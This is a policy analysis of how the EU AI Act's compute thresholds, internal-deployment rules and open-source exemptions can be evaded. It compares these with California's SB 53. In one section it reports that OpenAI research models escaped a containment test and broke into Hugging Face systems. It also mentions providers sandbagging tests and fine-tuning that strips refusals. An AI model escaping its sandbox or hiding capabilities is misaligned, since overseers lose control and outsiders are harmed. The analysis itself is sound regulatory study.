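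The total doesn't include the compute that a finished model uses to answer questions. A model with 37 billion active parameters performs about 3.7 × 10^13 operations to write a 500-token answer. If it reasons for 50,000 tokens first, it performs about a hundred times as many and may solve a much harder problem, but its training compute stays the same. The compute a developer uses to generate practice answers that teach a model to reason this way should count, because it is part of training.

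Developers would want cheaper and better models anyway, so none of this is necessarily avoidance. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* warned in February 2025, six months before the duties began, that efficiency, distillation and reinforcement learning undermined compute thresholds.

### Modified models and the one-third rule

Many companies start from someone else's model and train it further. The Commission considers such a company the provider of a new model only if it significantly changes the original's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rough guide, the Commission sets the threshold for further training at a third of the compute used to train the original model. For Llama 3.1 405B, that would be about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP.

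The guide is relative because retraining a large model on a given amount of data takes more compute than retraining a small one. Under a fixed number, the same modification would count as significant for the large model and trivial for the small one. If a company doesn't know and can't estimate how much compute the original took, it uses a third of the relevant threshold. For a model with systemic risk, this is 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, so a company modifying Llama 3.1 405B can use almost four times as much compute before reaching the cutoff if it knows the original figure.

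The rule creates a notch for models that begin just below the main threshold, where a small increase in added training could move a company from no provider duties to the full set. Suppose a company takes a model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and adds 2.9 × 10^24. The total is 1.19 × 10^25, but the company would normally not count as a provider because the modification uses less than a third of the original compute. If it adds 3.1 × 10^24, it becomes a provider. It would then apparently have to count the original compute too, under the rule on reused weights, and take on the systemic-risk duties.

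Compute is also a poor measure of what a modification does. A developer can make a model stop refusing dangerous requests with a tiny fraction of the original training compute. Technology's Legal Edge, a law-firm blog, notes that the Commission will judge significance case by case, so it could still treat such a change as significant. The Commission thinks few modifications currently reach the one-third threshold and describes the rule as mainly for the future.

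### Choosing which tests to report

A provider whose model is above the threshold can use weak benchmark results to contest the presumption, while providers below it might prefer not to publish strong results that could prompt the Commission to designate their models.

Yew and colleagues' predictions of benchmark shopping and sandbagging fit both situations. A provider contesting its classification could submit its model's average scores on general knowledge tests and omit its excellent scores on hacking tests. The guidelines make this harder by asking for details of the model's architecture, data and expected use of tools, which officials could use to estimate its expected capabilities. But the guidelines only "strongly advise" providers to submit these details. The Commission can withdraw an exemption that a provider won with incomplete or misleading information.

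Developers do not have to make a case for models below the threshold. To designate one, the Commission has to notice it, gather evidence and give reasons.

### Do models pile up below the threshold?

There seems to be no published statistical study of bunching at 10^25 FLOP, and no large developer seems to have said that it kept a model small to avoid the duties. The lack of such statements is only weak evidence that developers don't do this, because a developer that did would have little reason to announce it.

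Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, had identified more than 30 models above the threshold by June 2025. Developers announced about two such models a month during 2024. Many developers were therefore willing to exceed the threshold, but the count doesn't show how many chose to stay below it.

Some well-known open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, are on the cheap side. The estimates below use their developers' published figures.

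| Model | Release | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Estimated compute, FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's Llama 3.1 70B | July 2024 | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 |
| Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B | September 2024 | 72 billion | 18 trillion | 7.8 × 10^24 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B | April 2025 | 22 billion | 36 trillion | 4.8 × 10^24 |
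| Moonshot's Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24 |

Qwen2.5-72B is the most suggestive case. Its training compute is estimated at 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP, which would just reach the threshold if the true figure were 30% higher. Alibaba then moved to a design that used fewer parameters per token, and its estimated training compute fell.

Hardware limits and cost explain these model sizes better than an effort to avoid the threshold, though. Alibaba released its first 72-billion-parameter model in November 2023, shortly before EU negotiators agreed on the Act. It then kept that size but increased the training data from 3 trillion tokens to 18 trillion, which brought the model closer to the threshold. Models of about 70 billion parameters were already popular because their weights take up about 140 GB and fit on two 80 GB chips. Later designs that use fewer parameters per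 token are cheaper to train and run, which especially appeals to Chinese companies short of advanced chips. Meta released Llama 3.1 70B on the same day as the 405B version, so it was evidently not trying to keep the whole family below the threshold.

Models also end up at these levels because of budgets. Under the guidelines' assumptions about the H100, and at the price of $2 an hour that DeepSeek used in its estimate, 10^25 FLOP costs about $11 million in chip time, excluding staff, research and failed runs. A company that can spend only $5 million on its final run will land below the threshold with or without the law.

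Developers also had little reason to avoid the threshold until recently. The duties began in August 2025, but the Commission couldn't issue fines until August 2026, and providers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. A developer that expects the threshold to rise has even less reason to limit a model's training compute to stay under it.

Outside estimates of training compute are too rough to study bunching properly. If they can be wrong by a factor of two, a model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP may appear anywhere from 4.5 × 10^24 to 1.8 × 10^25, which would blur any cluster of models just below the threshold. The Commission receives better figures, but only from developers above the threshold. To detect bunching, it would have to ask developers below the threshold for the compute figures in their technical documentation.

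There is clearer evidence that some governments want to raise the threshold. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany had pushed for this to ease the burden on local firms. A higher threshold can take a company's model out of the systemic-risk class without the company changing anything.

### Compute as a first filter

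Heim and Koessler argue that compute is still the best available way to decide which models deserve a closer look. It is easy to calculate, and developers can estimate it before training. Because more compute costs more, a compute threshold also spares smaller developers. For a given design and training method, more compute generally produces a more capable model, which can do more damage if misused and which more people will rely on.

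They also think the measure is hard to cheat, because a developer that cuts compute usually ends up with a weaker and less risky model. If so, bunching just below the threshold would be mostly harmless. They see better algorithms as gradual technical progress rather than a way around the rule. But their argument assumes that the model's design and training method stay the same, and a developer can change both.

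Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, takes the opposite view in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). Hooker argues that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too quickly to support a fixed threshold. In one example, Llama 3 8B outperforms the older Falcon 180B, although it took about a fifth of the compute by the formula above. Hooker recommends thresholds that adjust over time and an index that combines several measures of risk. Cohere sells language models and so has a commercial interest in how governments regulate them, but anyone can check the comparison between the two models.

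Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker overlooks what such thresholds are for. They argue that a developer whose model crosses the threshold should have to notify the government and test the model, and that the test results, rather than compute alone, should determine which safeguards the developer must adopt. They think the EU AI Act mostly works this way.

This is a good defense against the complaint that the threshold catches harmless models. A developer wrongly caught has to pay for some testing and can contest its classification. The defense is weaker for models the filter misses, because their developers don't have to run the tests that would reveal the mistake. Heim and Koessler suggest combining compute with tests of capability or the number of users. Both could catch dangerous models that took little compute, but tests are harder to carry out and user numbers aren't available until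 after release.

### A figure from 2023

Two trends have made the threshold less accurate since negotiators settled it in December 2023. The largest training runs have grown about fourfold a year, according to Heim and Koessler. Algorithms have also improved. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. The table extends both trends over three years.

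| | End of 2023 | End of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute of a developer that started at the threshold and kept pace with the largest runs | 10^25 FLOP | 6.4 × 10^26 FLOP |
| Compute needed to match a model that took 10^25 FLOP in 2023 | 10^25 FLOP | 4.4 × 10^23 FLOP |

These are extrapolations, and the second is especially uncertain. If compute needs halved every 14 months, the slow end of the range Ho and colleagues gave, the figure would be about 1.7 × 10^24. Even then, a developer would need only about a sixth of the compute to match a 2023 model trained at the threshold.

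The threshold can therefore misclassify models in both directions. It covers a model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP that may be far behind the leaders and no more dangerous than many others, but excludes a well-distilled model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP that may be more capable than the first. Raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP would exempt the first model, along with some capable models between the old and new thresholds, and would leave the second exempt. Lowering it to 10^24 FLOP would cover the second model, but also a large number of ordinary ones.

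Whether the threshold should rise or fall over time depends on what "systemic risk" should mean. If a model is risky because it is among the most capable in the world, the threshold should rise as the leading models improve. If it is risky because it can do some specific harm, such as helping an amateur break into a power company's network, the threshold should fall as models with that ability take less compute to train. The Act's definition is closer to the first interpretation. A model that could attack a power grid in 2026 may therefore leave the systemic-risk class by 2029 because newer models have surpassed it, even though it would be just as dangerous if defenses hadn't improved.

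A threshold could also adjust automatically. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. A threshold set at a tenth of the largest training run so far would cover a steadier number, about 14 to 16 new models a year. But developers would find it harder to plan, because a model's classification would depend on what competitors had trained by its release. A moving threshold would also still not cover efficient models trained with little compute.

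The Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, and Article 51 requires it to do so when necessary to reflect the state of the art. In July 2025 Bertuzzi reported that the Commission planned to brief member states that September, and that experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), which describes an internal note seen by the news service MLex, lists a review of the threshold among the year's priorities. The note gave lower priority to the criteria for systemic risk, which could have helped identify capable models below the threshold.

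By April 2026 the Commission still hadn't committed to changing the threshold. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, wrote that tens of models would probably pass it in the coming months, and that the dispute was between keeping up with the market and keeping the law predictable. The threshold was still 10^25 in late July, days before the Commission gained the power to enforce it.

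### Enforcement since August 2026

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff shortly before then (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Every ordinary model that crosses the outdated threshold adds to the notifications and assessments these staff must read, leaving them less time to look for dangerous models below it.

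The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises model makers, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their additional duties. The AI Office also opened channels for complaints from the public, whistleblowers and companies that build on these models. These complaints could be especially useful for models below the threshold, whose providers don't have to report serious incidents under the systemic-risk rules.

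Even above the threshold, officials depend heavily on what developers tell them. Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, complained that the EU had learned from a company's blog post that two OpenAI models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). The Commission has since asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many such incidents occurred and what they changed afterward, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

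Uuk also describes an open letter in which researchers, members of the European Parliament and civil society groups urged the EU to verify what developers declare, including how much compute they use. Heim and Koessler think cloud companies could confirm these figures without revealing trade secrets. That would work for developers that rent chips, but a developer that trains models in its own data center has no outside supplier to check its figures.

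## Research models and models kept inside the company

A developer can also avoid many duties by not releasing its model. Product safety law usually starts to apply when a product goes on sale, because a car that never leaves the factory can't hit anyone. AI rules have mostly kept that starting point, but a company can immediately use an unreleased model on its own code, data and computers. This is called internal deployment.

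Internal use can be riskier than public use of the same model. Kwon and Casper (2026) note in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that companies often run "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request. Staff may also let a model change code, launch training runs or direct other AI systems. Customers, journalists and outside researchers notice many of the faults in public models, but they never see these versions.

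### How the AI Act treats a company's own use

The EU AI Act attaches duties to placing a system or general-purpose model on the market and to putting a system into service. Placing on the market means first making the system or model available in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, even free of charge. Putting into service means supplying a system for first use, to a customer or "for own use in the Union".

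The Act applies the phrase "own use," which sounds like internal deployment, only to systems. Article 2(1), which sets the Act's scope, does not mention putting a general-purpose model into service. This matters because the duties for frontier developers apply to models, specifically those trained with more than 10^25 FLOP.

Matteo Pistillo of Apollo Research, an organization that studies dangerous behavior in AI models, sets out the competing readings in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (2025). On the narrow reading, the Act does not apply to a general-purpose model until its developer releases it. The Act's definition of such a model supports this reading because it excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

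Pistillo finds a broader reading more persuasive. Staff can do little with a bare model until the company connects it to software, tools and data, which makes it part of an AI system. The argument then relies on Recital 97 in the Act's preamble:

1. A company builds its model into a coding agent for its staff.
2. Staff in the EU start using the agent, so the company has put a system into service for its own use.
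3. Under Recital 97, a model counts as placed on the market once its provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. The duties for models then apply.

Pistillo adds that the narrow reading would be odd, because the Act would then cover a weak, specialized system that a company used internally but exempt a frontier model used in the same way.

Pistillo is less convinced by the simpler argument that any use of a model in a company's business amounts to placing it on the market. The European Commission's guidelines do list some internal use as an example of placing a model on the market, but counting all business use would leave hardly any difference between the Act's two events.

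The Act covers organizations in the EU that use an AI system, and foreign companies whose systems produce output used in the EU. A laboratory in California might therefore come under the Act if it sends an internal system's research results to colleagues in Paris.

Pistillo's argument is weakest against another sentence of Recital 97, which he mentions only in a footnote. Under that sentence, the duties for models should not apply when a provider uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. An agent that files expense claims would probably be exempt, but writing much of the code for the company's next commercial model is harder to call inessential.

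The recital also says that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations, which supports covering the most capable internal models. But recitals only help courts interpret the Act's articles and cannot create duties. Pistillo still calls the question open.

### The two research exemptions

Article 2(6) exempts systems and models that a developer builds and uses "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Pistillo reads this exemption narrowly, because Recital 25 says that other AI systems used in research remain covered. The recital also treats product-oriented research separately, so a model that helps design a company's next product would not be exempt.

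The Act doesn't define scientific research, so Pistillo borrows from EU chemicals law, which treats research as scientific if it takes place under controlled conditions and involves less than one tonne of a substance a year. Work on developing a product or scaling up its production is a separate category. By analogy, a small model that researchers train to deceive in order to study deception would be exempt under Article 2(6), but a system that makes training runs more efficient would not be.

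Neither scale nor purpose reliably separates research from commercial development. Some pure science is enormous, as at the particle physics laboratory CERN. Purpose can change, since a learning method discovered in basic research may become the foundation of a commercial model a year later. The EU's data protection law also describes scientific research broadly enough to include privately funded work and technological development, so a company could cite it to argue that its own work counts as research.

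Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a system or model reaches the market or goes into service. Pistillo argues that this exemption ends when internal use begins. If only public release ended the exemption, a company that never planned to release a model could claim indefinitely to be testing it.

The table applies both readings to a hypothetical frontier developer.

| Activity | Narrow reading | Pistillo's reading |
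|---|---|---|
| Early experiments and tests before anyone uses the model | Exempt | Exempt under Article 2(8) |
| A small model built only to study deception | Exempt | Exempt under Article 2(6) |
| Staff in Paris use the model to build its successor | Exempt until release | Covered |
| The company sells access to the public in the EU | Covered | Covered |

Even the first row is more complicated than it looks. Arnold & Porter's *Generally Speaking* (2025) explains that the Commission treats a model's lifecycle and the accompanying duties as starting with the large pre-training run. Stan reports that the Commission's new power to evaluate models also applies before release. On the narrow reading, two identical training runs could therefore carry different duties if only one developer planned to release its model. An official would struggle to check such a plan, and the developer could change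 it at any time.

### Three gaps in supervision

Kwon and Casper examined the EU's AI Act, two US state laws and a US federal bill. They found three gaps: unclear scope, one-time assessments, and regulators' lack of information.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, a federal bill, would require developers to hand over code, training data and models on request, and would ban them from deploying a model without complying. But the bill defines deployment as giving access to someone outside the company, so the ban would not apply to models kept inside it.

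An assessment made at a single point in time suits products released in versions. An internal model may have no versions, because engineers can keep training it on company data, add tools and copy it for different jobs. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the Act, requires a new assessment after material changes, but the developer judges which changes are material. Suppose a company reassesses a model only when a single update improves its score on hacking tests by 10%. After 13 weekly updates that each improve the score by 2%, the score will be 29% higher, and the company will not have reassessed the model.

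The lack of information is the hardest gap to close. Kwon and Casper describe a circular problem in which regulators can demand details of a model only if they already know that it exists and that the law covers it. The Code ties detailed reports on a model's capabilities and test results to placing it on the market. For a model used only internally, officials mainly receive a general description of the company's safety procedures. In other industries, by contrast, the US nuclear regulator keeps inspectors at power plants, and drug companies must submit their trial plans to the FDA before testing begins.

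### What California asks about internal use

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, addresses internal use directly. It still treats released and unreleased models differently, because it defines deployment as making a model available to a third party. The main duties, which Kwon and Casper describe, apply in full only to the largest developers.

| Duty under SB 53 | Released model | Model used only internally |
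|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes, and it must cover catastrophic risk from internal use |
| Review of risk assessments | When deciding to release the model | When deciding to use it "extensively" inside the company |
| Public transparency report | Before release | None |
| Confidential risk summaries | Only for the developer's internal use of it | Every quarter |
| Report of a critical safety incident | Within 15 days | Within 15 days, noting the link to internal use |

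The framework must also cover whether a model could get around the company's oversight. Staff who work on these risks can report concerns anonymously. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar but gives developers 72 hours to report incidents and requires large developers to register with the state.

These laws narrow the safe category for internal models but don't abolish it. Neither defines "extensively", so a company could let thousands of employees use a model and still call it an experiment. Regulators receive summaries rather than test data and have no independent way to check them. Even so, California officials should hear about the risks of internal use four times a year, while EU officials may first have to establish that the Act applies.

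### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped their test environment during internal cybersecurity tests and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data sets. The models obtained a limited amount of private data from Hugging Face and compromised part of OpenAI's research network. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident mainly to a research model that the company had never intended to release.

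This is direct evidence that an unreleased model can harm outsiders. According to MLex (2026), a similar incident involving Anthropic followed.

How the incident came to light also supports Kwon and Casper's concern about information. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, four days before OpenAI connected the break-in to its own tests. If the models had stayed within OpenAI's network, no outside company would have had a break-in to announce. An OpenAI team had noticed early signs of the problem in late May. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, reports that staff also reviewed an alert on 27 June and decided not to stop the evaluation.

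Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act applied to the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident. *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, by the European think tank cep, points to the exemption in Article 2(8), since the model was unreleased and the evaluation was internal. In *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Lawfare, September 2026), Eliška Andrš takes the opposite view of unreleased models in general, arguing that companies cannot assume a model is outside the Act just because it stays in-house. She considers this especially important for AI systems that help build their own successors.

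Pistillo's reading may not resolve this case, because he accepts that testing before internal deployment is exempt. Article 2(8) could still apply if OpenAI was only testing the research model, but the exemption would be harder to claim if staff were already using it for other work. The exemption also does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and MLex notes that it is unclear how this applies when a model escapes from a test that was meant to be contained.

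The incident also involved a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which may have made it easier to bring under the Act. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) describes only the other model as unreleased. Another Lawfare article, *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026), concludes that developers had to report an incident like this one but may not have to report future ones. OpenAI did inform the Commission's AI Office.

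The Commission also asked OpenAI and Anthropic where in the EU the incidents had effects and, as Uuk notes, about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. These questions do not settle whether Article 2(8) covers the models.

KQED, a San Francisco broadcaster, reported that the incident fell outside California's AI law, SB 53. The law's definition of a critical safety incident mostly covers events that cause death, injury or catastrophic harm. It also includes some cases in which a model deceives its developer, but only if they show a materially higher catastrophic risk. A break-in that exposes some private data and injures nobody can easily fall outside this definition, even though the law covers internal use.

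### Why companies hold models back

Kwon and Casper predict that the most capable models may stay inside companies if regulators focus on releases. They do not identify any model that a developer withheld for this reason, and no developer seems to have said that it withheld a model because of legal duties.

Companies also kept models private before these duties existed. Pistillo notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before its release. When it was released in March 2023, the AI Act was still a proposal, and SB 53 was more than two years away.

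Companies have several ordinary reasons to hold a model back. A very large model may cost too much to run for the public but still be worth running for a few hundred researchers. Keeping it private also denies competitors a tool that speeds up research and the chance to train their own models on its outputs. A company may worry that customers will misuse the model, or that its security isn't yet good enough to prevent theft. But Kwon and Casper warn that internal use has security risks too, because a powerful internal model is a valuable target and competition encourages companies to start using it before they have secured it.

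A company may also fear what the model itself might do. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI quarantined the research model's weights and delayed reinforcement-learning runs for its frontier models. The company had never planned to release that model, so the incident does not show that such fears keep models off the market.

The incident showed one distortion that doesn't depend on anyone trying to avoid the law. The model mainly responsible was in the category with lighter duties because OpenAI had no plan to release it. If companies also hold back the models they consider dangerous, regulators will receive the most detailed information about the less worrying ones. This would hide risk from regulators without regulatory arbitrage, because the companies would have held those models back even without the law.

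A second distortion, so far only predicted, would be companies keeping models internal to avoid the cost of release duties. Suppose a company expects to earn €60 million from releasing a model, and complying with the duties costs €10 million. It would release the model. The value of using the model internally doesn't affect this choice, since the company can do that either way. If the duties cost €70 million, it would keep the model internal. A research model that would earn only €5 million from customers would stay internal even if the duties cost €10 million.

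Release duties at their present cost are therefore unlikely to keep a major commercial model off the market, but they could delay its release. If a new law required a three-month review before release, a company might use the model internally throughout the review. Researchers could look for such delays by comparing how long models stayed internal before and after the law took effect, but they would need dates that developers seldom publish. They would also have to separate the law's effect from that of companies' own safety concerns.

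### Room for testing and research

Developers have to test a model to show that it is safe enough to release. Some of these tests require weaker safeguards, because testers learn little about how well a model could hack if it refuses every hacking request. OpenAI gives this as its reason for reducing the safeguards in its July tests. If developers had to complete a full assessment before running any test, they would have no test results to put in it.

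Research also needs models that would fail a safety review. Scientists train small models to deceive people in order to learn how to detect deception, and a rule that treated these models as defective products would stop useful work. Kwon and Casper accept that a badly drawn line could burden legitimate research and that companies have trade secrets to protect.

The burden could be heaviest for researchers outside large companies. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) warns that scientists who publish code and models alongside their papers may become liable under the Act. Many lack the time, money and legal expertise to comply. A rule that applies only when a model is released can therefore cover a university group that shares a small model but not a company that keeps a much more powerful one to itself.

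This is a strong case for exempting tests and small experiments, but a much weaker one for exempting a model that thousands of employees rely on every day, even if the company calls their work research.

### Duties triggered by use or capability

Kwon and Casper suggest basing duties on what a model does inside the company. A developer might have to assess a model once staff rely on it for important work, connect it to sensitive systems or run it with reduced safeguards. These duties would match the risk fairly closely, but regulators would depend on the developer to tell them how staff use the model.

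They also consider a limit on the total computation a model may perform internally before an assessment. Under a limit of 10^24 FLOP, for example, a model that uses 100 billion parameters for each token could write about 5 trillion tokens, which would take 20,000 agents about a month at 100 tokens a second each. Cloud records could help verify the total, but the limit would be another proxy for risk. A developer could stay below it by switching to a smaller distilled model, and a dangerous model could do harm long before reaching it.

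Duties could instead begin when tests show a dangerous ability, such as skilled deception or autonomous hacking. This would cover a powerful model whether or not its developer released it. But it would bring back the incentive that Ball and Ramakrishnan criticized, because a developer could delay its duties by not testing for the ability.

Applying the same duties to internal and public use would give companies less reason to withhold a model. In the earlier example, the company saved €10 million in compliance costs by not releasing the research model. If it had to pay that amount to use the model internally, and still found it worth using, releasing it would add €5 million in earnings with no further compliance costs. The company might still keep the model private for security or competitive reasons.

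Better information would help under any of these triggers. Kwon and Casper propose that regulators receive underlying test data as well as summaries, and that developers keep inspectable records of changes to their models. They consider whistleblower protection essential, since employees may be the only people who know about a violation. Arnold and Llerena also call for stronger information-sharing requirements after the Hugging Face incident.

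Lawmakers could also make the testing exemption conditional on containment. The chemicals law that Pistillo cites already sets a similar condition by requiring researchers to have measures that limit people's exposure to the substance. An AI developer could likewise remain free to test a dangerous model if it isolated and monitored the test and promptly reported any escape. Under that rule, OpenAI would have had to report its models' unauthorized internet access when a team noticed it in May, seven weeks before Hugging Face announced the break-in.

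## The EU exemption for open-source models

The AI Act also places lighter duties on developers that publish their models. Publishing a model usually means posting its weights, the numbers it learned in training, so that anyone can download, run and change it. Lawmakers wanted to encourage this because open models help researchers and smaller firms. But a developer can't take the weights back once people have copied them, so if the exemption covers an unsafe model, the mistake is unusually hard to correct.

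### What the Act waives

Article 2(12), which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, exempts open-source AI systems from the Act unless they are high-risk, banned or subject to the transparency duties in Article 50. This exemption removes very little, because the systems it covers have almost no duties under the Act anyway. An open-source program that ranks job applicants is still high-risk, and an open-source chatbot must still make clear that it is a machine. Yew and colleagues, by contrast, call the Act's open-source exemptions generous.

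The exemption for general-purpose models matters more. The table is based on the European Commission's *Article 53*, an official copy of the rule as of July 2026, and the Commission's *General FAQ*.

| Duty | Closed model, no systemic risk | Open model, no systemic risk | Any model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
| Information for companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
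| A representative in the EU, for foreign developers | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Assessing and reducing systemic risks | No | No | Yes |

In its guidelines, the European Commission (2025) justifies the waiver partly by arguing that publishing a model already makes it transparent. Open developers keep the two duties on copyright and data because published weights reveal little about what a model was trained on. The transparency argument fails for the most capable models, since publishing a dangerous model's weights does not make it safe. The European Commission's *Recital 104* accordingly says that transparency and an open license are not sufficient reason to exempt a model with systemic risk.

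### The conditions

Orrick's *The EU AI Act* (2024) notes that the Act doesn't define "open-source", which gives the Commission some freedom to interpret the term. The July 2025 guidelines set conditions on the license, what the developer publishes and how it makes money.

The license must let anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model. A developer loses the exemption if it limits the model to research or non-commercial use, or requires an extra license once a product passes a certain number of users. The developer may still require users to credit it and to share modified versions on the same terms.

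The guidelines are less clear about safety restrictions in licenses. One paragraph permits proportionate limits on uses that would seriously threaten public safety or fundamental rights, while another says a license should not restrict use beyond credit and sharing terms. A developer that wants to be certain of the exemption therefore has a reason to leave safety restrictions out of its license.

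The developer must publish the model's weights, a description of its architecture, and information on how to use it, including its capabilities and limitations. The developer doesn't have to publish the training data or training code.

The Commission interprets monetization broadly. A developer fails this condition if it charges businesses but not academics, or offers the model only on its own website and shows users advertisements there. Collecting personal data from people who download the model also counts as monetization, unless the data is used only to keep the model secure. A developer may still sell optional support or a premium version as long as the free model remains fully usable.

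A developer can rely on this exemption without registering its claim, whereas a provider using the high-risk filter will have to register. The main outside check may be the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), since companies that build on a model suffer most directly from missing documentation.

### Open-washing and the openness index

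Companies were calling their models open long before the Act gave the word legal consequences. Critics call it "open-washing" when a developer claims openness but withholds data, documentation or usage rights. In *Rethinking open source generative AI*, Liesenfeld and Dingemanse (2024) examined 40 text generators and 6 image generators that their developers described as open. They scored each model on 14 criteria, including the openness of its training data, code, weights, scientific papers and license. On each criterion, a model received 1 point for open, 0.5 for partly open and 0 for closed.

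Roughly the bottom third of the text generators came with weights and little else. Models from Meta, Google, Cohere, Microsoft and Mistral ranked low. BloomZ, from the BigScience research collaboration, ranked near the top because its makers published its code and documented its data in detail. Meta's Llama 2 came with neither, although Meta also called it open source.

Before the Act was final, Liesenfeld and Dingemanse predicted that its exemption would make open-source status more attractive, and asked what would stop a company from publishing only its weights, the least informative part of a model, under an approved license. The Commission's conditions don't stop this, because they exclude models with restrictive licenses but not models whose training data is secret. BloomZ is much more transparent than such a model, but its license forbids certain harmful uses, so it would have to rely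 on the uncertain allowance for safety terms.

The 2024 survey is now mainly of historical interest. Dingemanse and Liesenfeld (2025) relaunched their ranking as a public database, the European Open Source AI Index. Its operators generated a new version on 27 August 2026. In July 2025, the index listed about 100 text models. OLMo, from the American nonprofit Ai2, ranked first, Moonshot's Kimi K2 55th and Meta's Llama 4 63rd.

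People who run open models at home are often less troubled by missing data. *Open AI in the Wild* (2026), a study of the online forum r/LocalLLaMA, found that users accepted they could never afford to retrain a large model, so they had little use for its full training pipeline. Releasing weights alone can therefore support the innovation lawmakers wanted, but it does much less for transparency, the exemption's other justification.

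### Three releases under the conditions

| Release | License | Possible obstacle | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 3, December 2025 | Apache 2.0, a standard open-source license | Training compute may exceed 10^25 FLOP | Exempt if below the threshold |
| Kimi K2, July 2025 | MIT, another standard license, with one added term | Very large commercial products must display the model's name | Probably exempt |
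| Llama 4 Maverick, April 2025 | Meta's own | Companies with more than 700 million monthly users need Meta's permission | Not exempt |

Llama 4 does not qualify for the exemption because its license includes a user limit, which closely matches one of the Commission's examples of a disqualifying term. The license also withholds rights from companies based in the EU, although the Commission says access must not depend on country of origin. Meta has until August 2027 to comply with the ordinary duties because it released the model before they took effect.

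Kimi K2's license requires products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display the model's name. The European Commission disqualifies licenses that restrict use above a certain number of users, but it allows developers to require credit. Displaying a name hardly restricts use, so Moonshot, the model's developer, has the stronger case that the license qualifies for the exemption.

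Mistral Large 3 has a suitable license, and Mistral can sell access to the model without losing the exemption because anyone can also download it for free. The European Open Source AI Index called the model "lightweight on openness", but that doesn't affect the exemption. Training compute does affect it, and because the model uses 41 billion parameters for each token, it would reach the compute threshold at about 41 trillion training tokens. Mistral's launch announcement did not give the number of tokens used in training.

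### Has the exemption changed what developers release?

Mistral's earlier Large models had a license that barred commercial use without a separate agreement. The company switched to Apache 2.0 four months after the Act's duties for general-purpose models began, and the timing is consistent with a response to the Act. But Mistral had used Apache 2.0 for smaller models since 2023, and by 2025 Chinese competitors were giving away strong models on similar terms. Mistral does not appear to have cited the exemption as a reason.

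Companies have several commercial reasons to publish models. Yew and colleagues note that outside programmers may improve a company's technology for free, that openness attracts researchers, and that a free model can undercut a competitor's paid one. Google was marketing its language model BERT as open source in 2018, three years before the Commission proposed the Act.

The savings from the exemption are also small compared with what a successful closed model earns. *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) analyzes a developer that can avoid a regulatory cost by making its model open enough. The developer loses revenue and pays for the release, but it saves hosting costs and gains in reputation. It meets the openness standard only if the regulatory cost it avoids exceeds its net loss from opening the model.

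Suppose publishing a model would cost a company €5 million in lost fees, save it €1 million in hosting and bring in €3 million of other business, for a net loss of €1 million. The company would keep the model closed even if the exemption saved it €400,000, the earlier upper estimate of compliance costs. The exemption would change the decision only for developers whose net loss was below €400,000. In the analysis by Qiu and colleagues, makers of the strongest models tend to keep them closed because they have the most revenue to lose.

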